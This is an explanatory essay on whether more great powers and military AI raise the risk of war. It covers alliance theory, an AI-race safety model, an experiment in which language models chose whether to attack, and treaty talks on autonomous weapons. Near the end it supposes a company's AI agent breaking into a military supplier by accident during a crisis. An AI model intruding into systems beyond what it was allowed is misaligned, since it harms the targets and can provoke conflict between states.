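Kenneth Waltz, who started much of the argument, thought two powers were safer. Wayman summarises his reasons in *Bipolarity and War* (1984). In the Cold War, each superpower deterred the other because it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and each was strong enough to restrain its own allies. In 1956, for example, the United States made Britain and France back down after they seized the Suez Canal. Waltz later wrote that when there are more than two great powers, states depend on alliances as well as their own strength.

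In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) gives three reasons to prefer two powers to more than two. Fewer pairs of states could fight, imbalances of power are rarer and easier to correct, and leaders are less likely to misjudge each other's strength and resolve.

Deutsch and Singer expected war to become less frequent and less intense as the number of powers grew (*Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, 1964). One reason is that states with several rivals have mixed loyalties. Egypt and Saudi Arabia fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s, but their shared hostility to Israel gave them a reason not to become permanent enemies. States on fair terms with both sides can also mediate.

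Deutsch and Singer's other reason is that attention is limited. With two powers, each can give the other all its attention, but with five, each can give a rival only a quarter on average. If a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards war, they reason, more powers should mean fewer wars. For example, if the minimum were 30 per cent, five powers that divided their attention evenly would never fight.

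But states don't divide their attention evenly, and AI may weaken the argument further. Software that sorts satellite images and intercepts lets a government watch four rivals about as closely as it once watched one. Deutsch and Singer acknowledged in a footnote that they had not allowed for radical changes in weapons. They also thought multipolar systems would eventually destroy themselves, though more slowly than tight bipolar ones. They hoped having a few more powers would allow time to find a better basis for world order, provided that states could slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

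### Counting the pairs

Among *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could go to war. The table shows the yearly chance of at least one war under two assumptions. In the first, every pair has a 1 per cent risk, independent of the others. In the second, each power divides its attention equally among its rivals, and a pair's risk falls in proportion to each side's attention to the other. Each pair's risk is then a quarter as high with three powers as with two, and a sixteenth as high with five.

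| Powers | Pairs | Constant risk per pair | Risk falls with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3 | 3% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.6% |

Mearsheimer's count of pairs and the attention argument can therefore both be right. Whether more powers raise the total risk depends on how quickly the risk per pair falls as powers are added. With five powers, the risk per pair would have to fall to about a tenth of its original level to keep the total at 1 per cent.

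Some pairs of powers are probably more likely to fight than others. Kempkey and colleagues cite research which found that about 5 per cent of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of wars. The nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs, but one of those is Britain and France, which are allies. Adding a power that is friendly to everyone adds pairs without adding much danger. Wayman gives an odd example from a rival study, which treated Finland and Mongolia in 1960 as a separate bloc, raising its count of pairs from 45 to 55.

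The risks of war between different pairs of powers may not be independent either, because allies join each other's wars. Suppose all ten pairs among five powers always went to war together or not at all. The yearly chance of war would then be 1 per cent instead of 9.6 per cent, but any war would involve all five powers.

Something like this happened in 1914. Germany felt surrounded and had only one European ally, so it promised Austria-Hungary its full support against Serbia. Austria-Hungary made demands that Serbia could hardly accept and prepared to invade. Russia mobilised, Germany began carrying out its plan for a war on two fronts, and within weeks most of Europe was at war.

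### What the record shows

Wayman tested the arguments on wars involving major powers from 1815 to 1965. He called the system multipolar when the two strongest powers held no more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities, which was true 34 per cent of the time. 27 per cent of the wars began in those periods, slightly fewer than one would expect by chance. But three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars that began in bipolar periods were small.

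He also measured whether alliances had sorted the powers into two camps, and found that this division was almost unrelated to how evenly they shared power. Wars tended to follow when alliances hardened into two camps in the twentieth century, but the opposite seemed true in the nineteenth. On the eve of the First World War, several powers of similar strength had divided into two blocs. This may be the worst combination, since every power needed to keep its allies and few could mediate.

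Wayman called his tests preliminary, and the link between multipolarity and large wars was weaker when he used a different cutoff between the categories. Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, concluded that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars. Wayman suspects that Haas confused the distribution of power with the pattern of alliances.

Mearsheimer's history gives clearer support to the view that two powers are safer than several. He counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, and none between the United States and the Soviet Union. If wars had continued at random at the earlier rate, the chance of having none from 1945 to 1991 would have been only about 6 per cent. But nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as bipolarity, so we can't tell from this record which of them kept the peace.

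Theorists also disagreed about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) contrasts the traditional preference for many powers with arms-control theory, in which each additional independent nuclear power threatens stability. The second view seems to fit military AI better, because the main worry is how many states could quickly start a very destructive war.

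### What AI adds

If two powers have no other serious enemies, the victim of an anonymous attack has one obvious suspect. With five powers there are four suspects, and one of them may want two others to fight. If investigators named the right state 90 per cent of the time, one reprisal in ten would hit a state that had done nothing, and the real attacker would escape.

AI could make such mistakes more common. Kempkey and colleagues cite work on deepfakes which found that synthetic media can be used to fake provocations, hide who is responsible and leave leaders less time to decide. Standards for labelling the origin of digital media might help with faked videos, but not with an unmarked drone. A drone's wreckage can also be misleading, because its parts may point to the country that supplied them instead of the one that launched it. China, for example, supplies an estimated 80 per cent of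 the critical electronics in Russian drones.

A weapon built against one rival can also alarm another. China might build missile launchers because of American submarines, but India could still see the launchers as a threat, and Pakistan would watch India's response. Software has the same problem, since a program that finds one country's mobile launchers in satellite images can probably be retrained to find another's.

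In Richardson's equations, a third state can turn a stable arms race into one without limit. In the two-state example given earlier, the restraint from cost (2) outweighed each state's reaction to the other (1), and both levelled off at 10 units of arms. If a third state with the same numbers joins, each state reacts to two rivals, and the two reactions cancel out the restraint from cost. Grievances then add 10 units a year to each arsenal without end. If each state instead reacted half as strongly to each rival, perhaps because its attention was divided, all three would level off at 10 again.

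Parity is also harder to agree on with more than two powers. Two powers can both be satisfied with equal numbers of warheads, but if each of three powers wants as many as the other two combined, all three can be satisfied only if none of them has any.

Alliances can draw other countries into a local accident. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case, because Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines. If a software error led an autonomous Chinese boat to sink a Philippine one, the United States would have to decide whether to fight. Promises to defend allies often deter, but in a study of 58 cases that Kempkey and colleagues cite, they failed to prevent escalation about 41 per cent of the time.

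Partners also share what they learn in battle. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from Ukraine, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian site that builds Shahed-type drones. Lessons from using Iranian Shaheds in Ukraine have gone into systems later passed to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Most Shaheds fly to coordinates chosen in advance, so these exchanges are better evidence of how AI weapons could spread than of how far they already have.

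### A race to be first

More competitors can also make each one more careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

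A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The risk of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

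The table applies the formulas for this and two other cases, with *µ* set at 2.

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, the risk rises with more teams and with more enmity between them. It falls as *µ*, the importance of skill, increases, because cutting corners then gains a team less. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

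As an exception to the general rule, adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues say that the model can extend to other arms races. It fits best when governments are racing towards a single goal, such as superintelligence, that would give an enormous advantage to whoever reaches it first. Most military competition has no such end point, because armies field one system after another and a state that comes second can still retaliate.

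The model may understate the danger for armies in one respect. In the model, only the winner's shortcuts can cause a disaster, but every army that fields a poorly tested warning system adds its own chance of an accident. If each army had a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one would be about 4 per cent with two armies and nearly 10 per cent with five.

The model's result about information is the hardest to apply to armies, because teams in the model judge the odds correctly even when they lack information. American analysts of the missile gap misjudged them, so better photographs removed a reason to arm. A government might reasonably want rivals to know how many weapons it has but not how close it is to a breakthrough.

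### Adding a third language model

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) directly tested the effect of adding a third player. In each round, copies of the same model chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, with payoffs ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. The game ended as soon as any player attacked, or after ten rounds if none did, but the models were told only that the number of rounds was unknown. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games with two players and 20 with three.

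War broke out in 65 per cent of the two-player games and 81.3 per cent of the three-player games. The rate rose for all four models, and in about half of the three-player wars all three players attacked at once. In the three-player games, the danger that another player would strike first also came up more often in the models' written reasoning.

Part of the increase comes from having a third player that might attack. If the copies of each model had decided independently and attacked as often as in the two-player games, the rate would have risen to about 71 per cent. Most of the remaining ten points come from Sonnet, which never attacked in its two-player games but went to war in six of its 20 three-player games. A difference that large would arise by chance about twice in a hundred. The other models had already gone to war in at least 75 per cent of their two-player games, so their rates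 had less room to rise.

The game leaves out most of what Deutsch and Singer thought would keep the peace. Players can't form alliances, mediate or attack only one rival. Letting players exchange messages cut the war rate to 42.5 per cent in a separate set of two-player games, but Chupilkin didn't test this with three players. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an extra player makes some models act more warily towards each other, but it can't settle the dispute about states, and Chupilkin doesn't claim it does.

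### How smaller wars could lead to a great-power war

Most wars don't begin between great powers. In their August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues describe two ways smaller wars could lead to a war between them. In the direct route, great powers back opposing sides and are drawn into fighting each other. The risk depends on how many smaller wars there are, how often great powers join opposing sides, how often that leads to a dangerous confrontation, and how often nobody defuses it.

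Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers on these steps, but an example shows why leaders' ability to defuse a crisis might matter most. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. Suppose there are 60 such conflicts in a year, great powers take opposing sides in 10 per cent of them, and 10 per cent of those become dangerous. If leaders defuse 95 per cent of the dangerous cases, the risk that they fail to defuse one is about 3 per cent a year. If AI leaves them less time and they defuse only 90 per cent, the risk doubles.

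In the indirect route, smaller wars make every later crisis more dangerous, even far from the fighting. They can weaken trust between great powers, push states into new alliances and make it normal to use weapons that no treaty covers. In the Sahel, for example, three military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. New patrons' promises are untested, and a rival may be tempted to test them.

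The Cold War is the main evidence against the direct route. The superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of wars without going to war with each other. But if there were 40 such wars, that record would still be consistent with a risk of up to about 7 per cent that each one would lead to a direct war. The record also depends on who counts as a great power, because Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea for more than two years. Soviet pilots fought the Americans there too, and both governments kept it secret. Keeping that secret would be harder today, when soldiers and bystanders publish footage of the fighting within hours.

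Backing a proxy can also help limit a war, because a government that can deny its involvement can back down more easily. Kempkey and colleagues point out that Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and that the greater danger came when it invaded openly in February 2022. Cheap drones may make deniable wars more common but each one less likely to spread.

Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that the proxy route will raise the risk of great-power war. They are almost certain that smaller wars speed up military AI, but leave open whether this makes a great-power war more likely. They estimate the direction of each effect, not its size, and their estimates hold only if capable AI reaches the states and armed groups that fight smaller wars. Some of the routes share a cause, the spread of AI weapons, so adding them together may count the same danger twice. AI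 could also reduce the risk if it gave governments better warning of a crisis.

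## What have states agreed, and what could limit the risk?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to take two more years to write rules that may or may not be binding. The United States and China have promised to keep people in charge of some military decisions, but neither can check whether the other is doing so.

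### The case for a ban

The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish between fighters and civilians, and to spare soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded. Supporters of a ban doubt that a machine can do this. If a drone searched a village of 20 fighters and 980 civilians, and classified 95 per cent of each group correctly, it would label 19 fighters and 49 civilians as fighters. If it attacked them all, 72 per cent of the people it attacked would be civilians. At 99 per cent accuracy, about a third would still be civilians.

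Opponents of a ban reply that people also make terrible mistakes, and that many autonomous weapons never have to make this judgement because their targets, such as incoming missiles, have no civilians inside. This is a good reason to treat weapons that target people differently from those that shoot down missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes roughly that distinction and, according to Anews, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

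Autonomous weapons could also make it harder to hold anyone accountable for civilian deaths. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian commits a war crime. If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake, a court might find nobody guilty, because the commander who launched it may not have foreseen the mistake and the programmer may have written the software years earlier for a different war.

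The counterargument is that a state remains responsible for whatever its forces do, and that human errors often go unpunished too. The US Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988, though the US government later compensated the victims' families. But the failure to punish human errors hardly justifies weakening accountability further. A state could fix part of the problem without a complete ban by requiring a named officer to approve the area, duration and type of target for each attack.

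Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. They think killing someone fails to respect the victim's dignity if no person decided that the victim should die. A sceptic might answer that killing someone with an artillery shell doesn't respect their dignity either, and that being shot by a human is no better for the victim. The objection's advantage is that better technology couldn't remove it, but people who don't share the intuition behind it have little reason to accept it. It seems most persuasive against weapons that select people by how they look or move on a sensor.

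The last argument for a treaty is that it could limit who else gets the weapons. A government that wants to massacre the people of a city needs thousands of soldiers, and some of them may refuse. Autonomous drones could let a much smaller group do it. Making weapons by the hundred thousand takes factories, and a treaty could stop law-abiding companies from selling finished weapons to anyone who asks. As opponents point out, it can't stop a terrorist from buying a camera and a cheap computer to build one. The ban on chemical weapons hasn't prevented every chemical attack either, but most people still want to keep it.

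### The case against a ban

Supporters of autonomous weapons say they could save civilian lives. They argue that a machine doesn't panic or seek revenge, and that it can hold fire until the target has been identified, because nobody on its own side dies if the enemy shoots first. But steering a weapon accurately is different from choosing the right target. The American missile that struck the school in Minab apparently hit a building that people had put on a target list. Ukrainian pilots get much of the benefit of software while still choosing the target themselves.

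A stronger argument is that a rule requiring human approval for every shot would leave cities and ships open to attack by anyone with enough drones. Horowitz and Kahn point out in their Council on Foreign Relations article that the Patriot missile system, like the Navy's shipboard gun, can fire faster than any human. If 100 drones arrived over five minutes and an operator needed ten seconds to approve each shot, one operator could approve only 30 shots in that time.

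But states can regulate such defences without banning them. The Red Cross's proposal would restrict a gun that fires only at missiles and drones rather than prohibit it. The same argument is harder to answer for drones that attack through jamming, because a drone that has lost its radio link must choose a target for itself or fail. Ukraine would lose some attacks to jamming if it gave up that ability, and it could hardly be expected to do so while Russia kept it.

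One objection is that rivals will cheat. Suppose a state gains 10 by secretly breaking a treaty and loses 30 if the others catch it. The state then loses on average by cheating if the chance of getting caught is more than one in three. If satellites would find a hidden missile base 90 per cent of the time, a penalty of 30 is more than enough to deter a state from building one. If inspectors would notice a change of software only 10 per cent of the time, the penalty would have to be more than 100.

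### Can anyone check?

Arms inspectors have usually relied on things they could count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), by two researchers at an American government laboratory, gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Because their warheads were arranged differently, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted.

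Fujimoto and Benz argue that nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers are studying how neural networks reach their outputs, but the results are not yet conclusive enough to convince all experts, let alone two hostile governments. AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons, which developed over decades, so negotiators could spend two years on rules for a kind of model that nobody uses by the time they finish.

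Autonomous drones pose a simpler problem for inspectors, because their software can be changed from one day to the next. Even an inspector who understood every line of code on a drone that waits for a person's approval couldn't be sure that the same drone would still wait the next day.

States could partly check whether rivals are complying with limits on military AI. A country that used forbidden drones every day would leave wreckage for its enemy to take apart, so large-scale cheating would probably be discovered. Weapons could keep a sealed record of who approved each attack, which a state could show to investigators after an incident. Negotiators could also limit things that outsiders can see, such as the number of armed drones near a border. None of this would reveal forbidden software that a state was saving for a major war.

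A treaty without inspections can still be worth having. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, but most parties seem to have complied, probably in part because biological weapons were of little military use to them. The Soviet Union breached it with an enormous secret programme. Autonomous weapons are militarily useful, so states can rely less on each other to show the same restraint.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

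The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. If each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time. In practice, most doubtful governments give way, so the few that refuse have great influence.

Governments held informal talks from 2014 and set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017. The group agreed on some general principles in 2019 and later worked on a draft text. Its report of September 2026 was meant to prepare for the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

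Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Khaama Press reports that they wanted a legally binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

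The United States and Russia opposed the talks, as Le Poidevin (2026) had predicted on the opening day in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. Russia then blocked the agenda, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Delegates did most of their arguing in private.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of those arguments. The table tracks the text over the week.

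| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
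| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours of the conference, and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold belongs to an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, so he isn't neutral. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, also said some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak.

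The American role is less clear. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text in September and November, and the United States did oppose a binding agreement. But the objections he reports from the final night were Russian. It is hard to know whether the Americans would have blocked the 2 a.m. wording by themselves, because Russia's refusal meant they didn't have to decide.

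The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners fear. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted a binding treaty. The bigger losses were the words "protocol", which would have made the result a treaty, and "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have given it some content.

The new mandate lets a group of government experts develop the instrument over two years and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the existing laws of war and which they can regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible. The parties would have to agree to it by consensus, so Russia or the United States could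 refuse again in 2028.

### The majority and the major powers

Russia and the United States are in a small minority at the United Nations on autonomous weapons. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on these weapons. The Red Cross, as quoted by Anews, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

The resolution isn't binding, so supporting it doesn't commit a government to much. That may explain why far more states backed it than the 100 or so that wanted binding rules in Geneva. Another reason is that at least 65 of the UN's 193 members have never joined the Geneva convention. American opposition is fairly recent. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a similar resolution in the General Assembly in December 2024.

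The majority could write a treaty without the major powers. States frustrated with the Geneva convention did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and others did it for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have more than 100 parties and have probably made the weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use.

But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty because they wanted mines to defend their borders. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem. It might well reduce the weapons' spread to smaller armies and armed groups, but would do little about a clash between Chinese and American drones unless China or the United States joined.

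### Why states banned blinding lasers

In October 1995, the parties to the Geneva convention adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and others had campaigned for a ban since the 1980s, and the parties had to reach consensus, as they still do.

Several things made it easier for states to agree to ban blinding lasers. Armies had built few of them and didn't depend on them, although a Chinese company was already offering one for export. Commanders had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and they could easily imagine their own troops coming home blind. Cheap lasers might also have spread quickly to terrorists. The United States had its own laser projects and at first resisted a ban, but changed its policy in September 1995.

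The protocol also covers only weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes injure people's eyes. It doesn't cover lasers that dazzle temporarily either. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of briefly blinding some of its sailors with a laser. China said it had used a harmless device to measure distance, but even if the Philippine account is correct, the ship did not clearly break the protocol.

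No army is known to have used blinding lasers on any scale since. The protocol is probably part of the reason, but it has no inspection system, and we can't tell how many armies would have wanted the weapons without it.

The ban on blinding lasers is a poor precedent for banning all autonomous weapons. Navies have relied on autonomous defences for decades, and both sides in Ukraine are working hard on drones that can attack without a radio link, so a ban would require governments to give up something they already value. Autonomous weapons are also harder to define, because the same drone may or may not be autonomous depending on its software.

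The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a better precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people than for a broader one. Few armies depend on these weapons so far, and a state could give them up while keeping its missile defences and its weapons against tanks. The 1995 ban also suggests that states should hurry, since armed forces had little to lose when states agreed to it. Two more years of talks may make such a ban harder to get.

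### Promises between rivals

Most measures between rival powers are attempts at confidence-building, which means reducing the risk of war through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control because governments are still working out what they want from AI. Arms control in general is also in decline. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

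| Measure | What it might prevent | Can others check compliance? | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | A machine deciding to launch | No | The other seven nuclear-armed states, though Britain and France have made a similar commitment, and Russia, India and Pakistan have separately voiced support for human control |
| US-Chinese understanding on military AI, 2026 | A major operation that no person approved | No, and there is no published text | All other states |
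| US-Chinese incident channel, 2026 | Mistaking an AI accident for an attack | Partly, because a failure to warn may come out later | All other states |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Accidents caused by poor testing or too much trust in software | Only from what governments publish | China and Russia, among others |
| REAIM summits, from 2023 | Similar accidents | No | Russia; China and the United States did not back the 2026 text |
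| Incidents agreement (proposed) | Automated forces provoking each other | Mostly, by watching how the other side behaves | Anyone who doesn't sign |

#### Human control

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no legal force and doesn't cover early-warning systems. Both leaders probably meant it, because neither would want a machine to make that decision for him. For the same reason, it probably changed little about either country's plans.

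Two years later, American officials claimed a broader agreement. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" that AI makes and then to "major" military actions. The first promise covers far more. It would rule out a ship's gun firing automatically at a missile, while the second could still allow two patrols of autonomous boats to sink each other.

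Neither version appears in a written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. So the two leaders may have agreed only on a general principle, which Bessent then made sound more definite.

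Another question in the Czech article is whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to approve every strike, and nobody has answered it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders might come to rely on AI recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a conflict. The governments could usefully develop such scenarios together, since this would reveal few secrets and might show each side which of its systems most alarm the other.

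#### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two countries held their first official dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that Bessent led the US team and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs China's trade negotiations, led the Chinese team.

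Trump and Xi agreed at the White House later that month to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the purpose was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

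The White House promised that the United States and China would hold the dialogue by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gives 27 November as the agreed date of the next round. There appears to be no public report that this round took place, and the summit in Shenzhen a week earlier was a separate meeting.

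A prompt warning from Beijing could help in the case described earlier, in which a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American military supplier during a crisis. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If Beijing would send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents, but would also falsely claim an accident after 20 per cent of deliberate attacks, a warning should lower the officials' estimate to 20 per cent.

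Silence would raise it to 80 per cent. Having the channel therefore creates a danger, since a government may be silent only because it doesn't yet know what a company's software has done. The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing that a missing alert proves nothing in the first few days, though frightened officials might forget this in a crisis.

Public statements don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trade officials could reasonably discuss a commercial model that has gone wrong, but they don't command ships or aircraft, so a collision between military drones would need a line to the armed forces.

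A hotline may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. An incident channel is most useful if both sides already use it regularly for small problems.

#### Declarations for everyone else

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Their commitments include testing military AI throughout its life, training people to understand its limits and being able to switch off systems that don't work as intended. If armies did all this, they would probably have fewer accidents like the Patriot shootdowns.

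The declaration is voluntary, and endorsers don't inspect one another. An early version promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left that out. The biggest gap is that China and Russia haven't endorsed it. If the United States and Britain both test their software well, American forces are less likely to shoot at a British aircraft than they were in 2003, but their testing doesn't make Chinese software any safer.

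The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both supported a general call for responsible use. China did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present backed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The summits still let officers from many countries compare problems, but they have become less useful as a way to restrain the great powers.

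#### An agreement for encounters between machines

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed and harassed one another, and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their ships were to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. The two navies were also to give a few days' warning of dangerous exercises and meet every year to review complaints.

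Michael Horowitz suggests a similar agreement for autonomous systems, in which states would share information about the military machines they have deployed that use learning software. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. A version with rules of behaviour might set a minimum distance between one country's drones and the other's ships, ban mock attacks, and require a signal when no person is steering.

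These rules would address the problem of two automated systems setting each other off. In the earlier example, the number of responses grew without limit if each one triggered more than one other on average. Suppose the average is 1.1. If an agreed distance between drones prevents half of the responses, the average falls to 0.55 and the exchange dies out after about two responses.

Compliance is also much easier to verify than it would be under a ban. A captain can use radar to check whether a drone is keeping its distance, without knowing anything about its software. The signal that nobody is steering a drone would be an exception, since a state could lie about it. But the state would have some reason to be honest, because an opponent who knows that a drone is automated is less likely to think a malfunction was ordered.

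The 1972 agreement didn't prevent every dangerous encounter. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there, and rules on safe behaviour couldn't settle that. China and the United States have similar disagreements in the South China Sea. An incidents agreement can help governments that want to avoid accidents, but it can do little to stop a government that is trying to force another country's ships out of an area.

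China has also broken off military talks to show displeasure, as it did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The regular maritime meetings stopped just as tension around the island rose. But such agreements can be reached quickly. American and Soviet negotiators finished the 1972 agreement only about seven months after their first round of talks began. China and the United States could start with uncrewed boats in one stretch of sea, without waiting for negotiators in Geneva to define an autonomous weapon.
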